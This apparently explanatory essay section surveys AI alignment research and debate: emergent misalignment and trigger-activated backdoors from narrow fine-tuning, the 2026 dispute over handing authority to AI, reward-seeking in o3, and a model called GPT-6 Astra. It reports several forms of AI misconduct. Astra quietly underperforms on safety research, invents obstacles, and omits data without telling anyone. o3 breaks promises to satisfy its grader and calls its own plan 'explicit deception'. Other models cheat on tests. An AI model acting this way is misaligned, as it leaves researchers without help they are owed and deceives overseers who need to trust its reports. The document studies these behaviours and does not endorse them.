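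Even if the realist is right on every point, a superintelligence could be perfectly moral without being benevolent toward the people who built it. Suppose the moral truth is that the universe should contain as much happiness as possible. A machine that understood this might replace farmland with computers running minds far happier than any person. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of result in 1998, when he told Bostrom that it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans.

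### Values learned from human writing

The orthogonality thesis covers every machine that could exist, but companies build only a few kinds. Bostrom mentioned in 2012 that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although these could be corrupted in the process. Nobody has copied a brain, but developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing. This has led to a more modest version of the old hope, that a model will learn decent values from its training data.

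Training on human writing could plausibly make an AI benevolent. To predict the next word in an advice column, a network has to represent what the columnist would consider kind or selfish. But the same training teaches it to predict what con artists and tyrants would say, because the text includes them. The hope of a benevolent AI therefore depends on how well the later training, which turns the network into a helpful assistant, selects the right character.

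Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that language models had undermined part of the older case for alarm. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had stressed how hard it would be to write down what people value. In a 2007 story, Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building as fast as possible. The building explodes, and the blast throws her body clear. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive, and any list of such conditions is likely to have gaps.

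A person can now describe that outcome to a model and ask whether it was a good rescue. GPT-4 could give sensible answers to questions like this in 2023. Barnett argued that developers therefore have something close to the missing list, a program that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and that people can inspect and use. He thought this showed that one part of the alignment problem was much easier than Yudkowsky and others had led people to expect, but he didn't claim that it solved alignment.

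Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people wanted, and that the hard part was making it care. The record supports them on this. Rob Bensinger published an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013, long before GPT-4, and Bostrom drew the same distinction in 1998.

Barnett still has a point, because an AI needs a target as well as a motive, and people used to think that writing down the target was also very hard. A model with good judgment can grade another model's behavior during training, which a list of rules full of gaps could not do well. The problem then becomes whether the model being trained learns to care about the values or only about pleasing its grader, which depends on how reinforcement learning shapes goals.

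### Narrow training and broad bad behavior

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, showed how easily further training can select the wrong character. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

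The retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, which is probably a better guide to how widespread the change was.

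| What the training examples contained | Bad answers to the eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0% |
| Secure code | 0% |
| Flawed code, with no warning to the user | About 20% |
| The same flawed code, requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Flawed code only when a marker was present | About half with the marker, under 0.1% without it |

The security class is the most informative case. The model wrote the same code, but the request gave it a legitimate purpose and the broader change disappeared, so the code itself can't be the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would slip a flaw past a trusting user. The last row is worrying because a tester who didn't know the marker would find almost nothing wrong.

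Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were bad, and nearly all of the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

#### Why it spreads

One explanation is that a model learns to be malicious in general more easily than it learns to be malicious only about code. Flawed code in the training data is consistent with either, but human writing is full of generally malicious characters and has hardly any whose malice is limited to code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues could train a model to give bad advice only on medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changes in its behavior elsewhere. The version that misbehaved more broadly also did better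 on the training examples for the same amount of change in the weights.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in models after the harmful training. In the original training text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced bad answers, and weakening it in a retrained model reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior largely undid the damage.

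In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the reprogrammed Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the original Terminator. None of the training examples had shown those goals, and the model inferred them from what it had already learned about the films.

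These results count against the idea that learning from human writing makes a model reliably good. After training on flawed code, GPT-4o presumably still knew what people consider right, but it stopped acting on that knowledge. Bostrom described this gap between knowledge and motive in 1998, though GPT-4o is well short of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and others read the result more hopefully. He wrote in February 2025 that he hadn't predicted it and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training a model to do one bad thing makes it worse at everything, its good qualities must be connected, and training it to do one good thing might improve the others. The quick recovery in OpenAI's experiment, which took a few hundred examples, fits this. But a few thousand examples can still corrupt such a model. The experiments also used training examples that were bad by design,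 so they give little idea of what happens when developers reward bad behavior by mistake in a small fraction of cases.

### The dispute of November 2026

People in the 1990s argued about whether a superintelligence would be benevolent. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let even a benevolent one make their decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, *Axios*) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once doing so was safe. The reasoning starts from examples like self-driving cars. If a machine drives more safely than people, insisting on human drivers means more deaths, and the same might one day be true of medicine or disaster prevention.

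Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. He had also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy, and described in a 2024 essay an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. A company slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

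Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not trade away self-determination. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". The argument doesn't depend on the machine having bad values, so it would also apply to the moral superintelligence Yudkowsky once hoped for.

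He thought letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, would save many lives, but that society might want limits where it threatened jobs or where AI built its own successors with too little supervision. The distinction between tasks and government is clear for driving a car but much less clear for setting interest rates, which is both. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks or said where the limit on self-improvement should be. An *Axios* spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its report (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

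Other executives had already defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency was "a terrible sales pitch". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about control while selling the same kind of product, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on this point. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that people would end up "like pet Labradors". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave people, not robots, dominion over the earth.

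Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and thought other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. The closest he could find to a contrary statement was the slide, which he dated to 2023 and which Amodei hadn't presented.

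Some people who expect humans to hand control to AI don't want it to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. The employee said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation a "silent consensus" and said that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

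*The Silent Consensus*, Ball's OpenAI essay on the subject, describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. Ball imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them, and its competitors have the same incentive to remove theirs. This applies Vinge's argument about competition to managers instead of safety rules, and it would work the same way whether or not the AI was benevolent.

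On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the average loss per token, $\bar{L}$:

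$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\bar{L}}$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better prediction lowers the number. Setting a minimum perplexity restricts a model's ability whatever its values are. This is useful if nobody can verify those values, but measuring perplexity can't replace testing them. GPT-4o, for example, probably predicted ordinary text about as well after its training on flawed code as before. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

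Mowshowitz thought none of the companies had a workable alternative to a handover. The only plan he knew of that avoided a handover and was less likely to fail than one was not to build superintelligence. He discussed a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of any misaligned AI. The proposal would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz wrote that Barak didn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

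## Goals learned in training instead of written by programmers

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in 1998 about which values to build into a superintelligence, both expected a programmer to write them down. Such a machine would pursue the wrong goal if the programmer had written the wrong thing. Developers of current models reward behavior instead, and because a model can score well for many reasons, they may not know which goal it has learned. This is the largest change deep learning made to the threat model, the step-by-step account of how a system could cause harm.

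### Goals as code

A planning program of the early 1990s took a written goal and a list of possible actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave a planner explicit conditions against causing harm. A "dont-disturb" condition specifies something the program must not make untrue, even to achieve its goal. Under a "restore" condition, the program must put something back afterward, unless that conflicts with its goal. If a plan threatened harm, the program could add steps to remove the danger.

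Suppose a planner's goal is to free up disk space, and a dont-disturb condition requires every file without a backup to go on existing. The planner won't delete such a file without first backing it up, but it could erase the file's contents, because an empty file still exists. The program would then have done exactly what its programmers wrote, and they could find their mistake by reading the condition.

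Weld and Etzioni predicted that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless there was a credible way to make them safe, but customers have accepted such agents without requiring one.

Yudkowsky's 2001 design was far more ambitious. That June he told the Extropians list that a supergoal is whatever a mind regards as desirable in itself, while a subgoal is desirable only as a means to something else. His AI would have a single supergoal, friendliness. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI would value everything else only as far as it expected that to serve friendliness. If it concluded that an upgrade would make it less friendly, it would have no reason to install it.

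Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes and wanted the AI to help find them. It would treat their description of friendliness as evidence of what they meant, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats a person's decisions. If a programmer typed that friendliness means making people smile, and was later horrified by the result, the AI would conclude that the definition was wrong. The design was also meant to survive errors in the goal system's structure and in the philosophy behind it. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he had set out to find a strategy that would "always" work, although he granted that enough simultaneous errors could break any system. The programmers still had to get right whatever made the AI look for their errors.

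A dispute between Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky brought the discussion closer to machine learning. Hibbard, a computer scientist, had suggested that superintelligent machines could learn to recognize human happiness and take it as their goal. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Yudkowsky's reply, in which programmers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then wire it into an AI as the definition of success. The network might also classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile, and a powerful enough AI might then fill the galaxy with such drawings. The programmers still choose to use the network as the AI's goal, but training determines what the network counts as a smile. Hibbard objected that the comparison with a badly trained image classifier doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general, presumably because such a system keeps getting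 feedback as it acts.

### Several goals that fit the same training

Feedback corrects many mistakes, but it evaluates only behavior. When an attempt scores well, the algorithm strengthens whatever produced it, including the reasoning that came before the final action. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes this as reinforcing a motivation along with a skill, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. If two motivations lead to the same high-scoring behavior, the score does not favor either one.

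In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a simple video game to show that an agent can learn a different goal from the one intended. They trained the agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it reliably did so. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

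The same thing can happen with a coding model. Suppose developers train one on thousands of small programming tasks, each with written instructions and automatic tests. The model scores 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training might produce a model that tries to do what the instructions ask ("do the task") or one that tries to work out what the tests will accept ("satisfy the grader"). One of the tasks is to add 8% sales tax to a price, so a $100 item should come to $108. The table compares the two models when the tests are right and when somebody has mistyped the expected answer as $180.

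| Situation | "Do the task" | "Satisfy the grader" |
|---|---|---|
| Training, correct test | Answers $108 and scores 1 | Answers $108 and scores 1 |
| Training, mistyped test | Answers $108 and scores 0 | Answers $180 and scores 1 |
| In use, mistyped test | Answers $108 and points out the mistake | Answers $180, and a shop overcharges its customers |
| In use, no test | Answers $108 | Depends on what the model guesses a grader would like, or on its other habits |

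If every test is correct, a model that aims to satisfy the grader and a model that aims to do the task get identical scores. A mistyped test is worse, because it rewards the first model and penalizes the second.

Whatever developers reward, a model that correctly predicts the reward will appear to have learned the intended lesson. Developers can add training tasks on which the two goals lead to different behavior, with a grader that catches the cheating, but a model that is good at satisfying graders will detect the stricter grader, answer honestly on those tasks, and score 1 again. This is much harder to fix than an agent's habit of running to the right, which fails as soon as the coin moves.

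A model's earlier training may affect which goal it learns from later training. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program trained two copies of a model on the same list of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. Developers may therefore be able to influence which explanation a model adopts, though the researchers had not yet tested whether that influence survives heavy reinforcement learning.

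### Why nobody can read the goal from the weights

In Yudkowsky's design, a programmer could have read the supergoal in the goal system, but a trained network has no labeled place for one. Whatever makes it prefer one outcome to another is spread over many weights that it also uses for grammar, arithmetic and everything else.

This might become easier. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who thinks networks are much tidier inside than researchers had assumed. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he found that about 90% of the neurons (the network's simple units) seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. His most optimistic conclusion, that this could be most of what is needed to understand a network, is still speculative.

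Even a complete list of what every neuron does might not reveal a model's goal. A model whose goal is to do the task needs a concept of the tests, because running them is a good way to catch bugs. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader needs a concept of what the user asked for, because the tests usually check that. An investigator would therefore find both concepts in both models, and would have to change one of them and see whether the behavior changes to learn which one controls it.

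Anthropic has done this in a limited way with Claude Fable 5. Its researchers found that the model's internal patterns differed between training tasks that were easier to cheat on and those that were harder, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward, so the model was using what it knew about the grader, at least on those tasks. This doesn't show what the model was using that knowledge for, since a model trying to do the task properly could also think about the grader.

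### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) found a way to tell the two goals apart from outside the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behavior changed to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

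To teach the model what the grader rewarded, researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, until it had absorbed their claims as background knowledge. Simply telling the model would have looked like a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't just imitate an example.

A model that learns its grader rewards something may reasonably guess that users want it too. The researchers therefore always gave the grader a preference that conflicted with someone else's. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

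| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version of the model and by about 68 in the late one. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. In one transcript, the late version wrote that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would run the tests anyway. It called its own plan "explicit deception", then carried it out.

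The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The 9% figure is more revealing, because it means that the model almost stopped breaking promises once it believed that the grader disapproved. It could presumably lose this honesty just as easily.

Højmark and colleagues also used preferences unrelated to ethics, such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotation marks in code. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and averaged the results over 14 kinds of coding task. The grader's influence grew over the run, whether its preferences conflicted with those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of these other three, the results changed little between versions, which makes it less likely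 that later versions were simply better at learning from documents. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a more general tendency to follow graders' preferences.

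The main result comes from a single training run, and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training given to the one OpenAI sold. Most of the tasks were short. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that cares about approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would behave alike under supervision, but they might behave very differently without it.

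In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short, or too different from the original model's, to produce it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents to work. Nobody outside the original team has yet shown that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking in this sense.

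### Doing less on safety research

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported a problem that looks quite different. Its researchers had noticed in August that GPT-6 Astra was oddly bad at helping with safety and alignment work. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. One project on AI sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

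OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the tasks in each pair used technically identical code and differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI scored how much of the work the model had done against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

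OpenAI then removed some kinds of attempt to see what remained of the gap.

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which Astra expressed some unease but neither refused nor wrote down a plan to hold back. The unease may not have caused the gap, since whatever makes a task look dubious could produce both the doubts and the poor work. Removing every attempt that expressed doubt also changes which tasks are left. However, OpenAI found that instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with caution causing it.

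Excessive caution is also OpenAI's preferred explanation. Many of the tasks involved things a model might reasonably object to, such as training another model to evade monitors. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions from other researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that the motive didn't seem very malicious. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

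Two of OpenAI's cases support Nanda. In one, Astra decided not to supply a fix because the fix might help an experiment in evading monitors, and it didn't tell the researcher. In the other, it left a grading model's reasoning out of data it had been asked to export and chose not to mention this. Among employees' everyday requests, Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, since the experiment suggests that Astra usually withholds help without writing it down.

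OpenAI hasn't found the cause of the gap, which grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one grader scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full completion of the task, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was responsible. The company also identified a set of training examples that made models more likely to invent permission problems. Subtracting the weight changes those examples produced closed the gap, but other experiments didn't show that the examples alone could explain it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning.

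### Why a habit spreads during training

Reward seeking in o3 and underperformance in Astra both grew during reinforcement learning, although nobody set out to reward either. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this can happen with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $z$ be 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be how strongly training favors that attempt. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the trait's average frequency as

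$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to do better than attempts without it, even if the trait doesn't cause the success. The trait can "hitchhike" on something else that does, as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

If 2% of the sales-tax model's training tasks have mistyped tests, attempts that aim to satisfy the grader always score 1, while attempts that aim to do the task average 0.98. If each round of training also makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the share that aim to satisfy the grader grows from 1% at the start to 7% after 100 rounds, 36% after 200 and 81% after 300. With no mistyped tests, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 1%.

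Real training algorithms are more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026. They aim to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare these pressures without relying on verbal arguments. They predict, for example, that more varied training with the same total compute favors strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

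Some arithmetic shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each update in which a habit helps multiplies the odds of that habit by 1.01. A habit that helps on only one kind of task is reinforced 10 times, and its odds rise by about 10%. A habit that helps on every kind is reinforced 1,000 times, and its odds rise about 21,000-fold. Developers usually add variety hoping that a model will learn the general lesson, but variety could also favor the habit of working out what the grader will reward, because that helps on every kind of task.

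Doing what the user asked is also a broad habit. The argument explains why training favors broad habits over narrow tricks, but not which broad habit it favors. Neither framework explains how a trait first arises. Researchers can also track a trait only if they can tell which attempts have it, which is difficult with the sales-tax model because the two goals produce the same answer on 98% of its tasks.

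### Whether the older arguments still apply

Critics such as the AI researcher Quintin Pope think the older case for alarm assumed a system with an explicit goal that it tries to maximize. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, for example, looked for an architecture that would "reliably and autonomously pursue a set of objectives". Pope argued in 2023 that training doesn't produce this kind of system. On this view, a trained model has many tendencies that different situations bring out, much as people do, and these tendencies depend on what training rewarded. Alex Turner had made a related point in 2022, that reward shapes a network but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal.

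In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that nobody writes a modern AI's goals, but they say this makes matters worse, because a programmer can at least read a badly written definition. They compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. This would have been hard to predict from the process that produced the taste. They also expect training on difficult tasks to produce systems that pursue goals persistently, because persistence helps with such tasks.

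The best evidence for the critics comes from a model that Anthropic trained badly on purpose. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated inventively on tests. But when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape, it refused and was no worse than the normal model. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

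This behavior is what one would expect from a model that cares about graders and sees none, rather than from a model with a single goal governing everything it does. Højmark and colleagues worry that nothing anchors a reward seeker's behavior when no grader is present. Hacker Opus seems to have fallen back on its ordinary good character, which is more reassuring. But it did so only when it thought nobody was grading it, and a model can be wrong about that.

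The critics can also point to training that worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's normal training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some on subjects the extra training hadn't covered. This result is expected if developers' rewards largely determine what a model becomes. But a model that seeks reward would also do better on benchmarks after learning that graders reward honesty, so the improvement would be stronger evidence if it also appeared where the model had no reason to suspect a test.

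Astra's underperformance is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI had not intended it, the previous model hadn't shown it, monitors mostly missed it, and its cause is still unknown. Soares wrote that this sort of surprise "signals that you have no idea what's going on in there". That overstates the case a little, because researchers noticed the problem in ordinary work, measured it and found a change to the weights that removed it. The apparent motive, squeamishness about dangerous research, is also far from an alien goal. It looks like an exaggerated version of something OpenAI did train for.

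Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to conclude from ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many possible goals fit any training record and that very few leave room for people. Nora Belrose and Pope answered an argument of this kind in 2024 by pointing out that the same reasoning would imply that trained networks can't generalize to new inputs. If a network learns a yes-or-no rule for 1,024 possible inputs from 500 examples, $2^{524}$ rules fit all the examples, and nearly all of them do about as well as guessing on the other 524 inputs. Trained networks often do far better than that, so training clearly doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit.

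That is a good answer to anyone who only counts possible goals, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will learn to do the task or to satisfy the grader. Both goals are simple and fit the training, so a preference for simple rules could favor either. In Højmark and colleagues' results, o3 moved toward satisfying the grader as training went on. These results count against the hope that a model simply absorbs what its developers intended. They don't support Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation of strange, unpredictable goals, because satisfying the grader is about the most predictable wrong goal a model could learn.

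Omohundro's argument about the chess robot doesn't depend on where a goal came from, so it applies to a trained model to the extent that the model plans ahead to achieve something. The writer nostalgebraist, whose views the same Astral Codex Ten essay describes, distinguishes such planning from reflexes. A model that opens every answer with a clickbait phrase, even after a user has repeatedly asked it to stop, isn't pursuing a goal and has no reason to resist being switched off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did plan for days, but their goal was a passing score, which ends with the test, whereas a robot whose goal is to win every future game of chess has a reason to stay on indefinitely. Nobody has shown that training gives models goals that last from one task to the next. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, which are poorly suited to detecting such goals.
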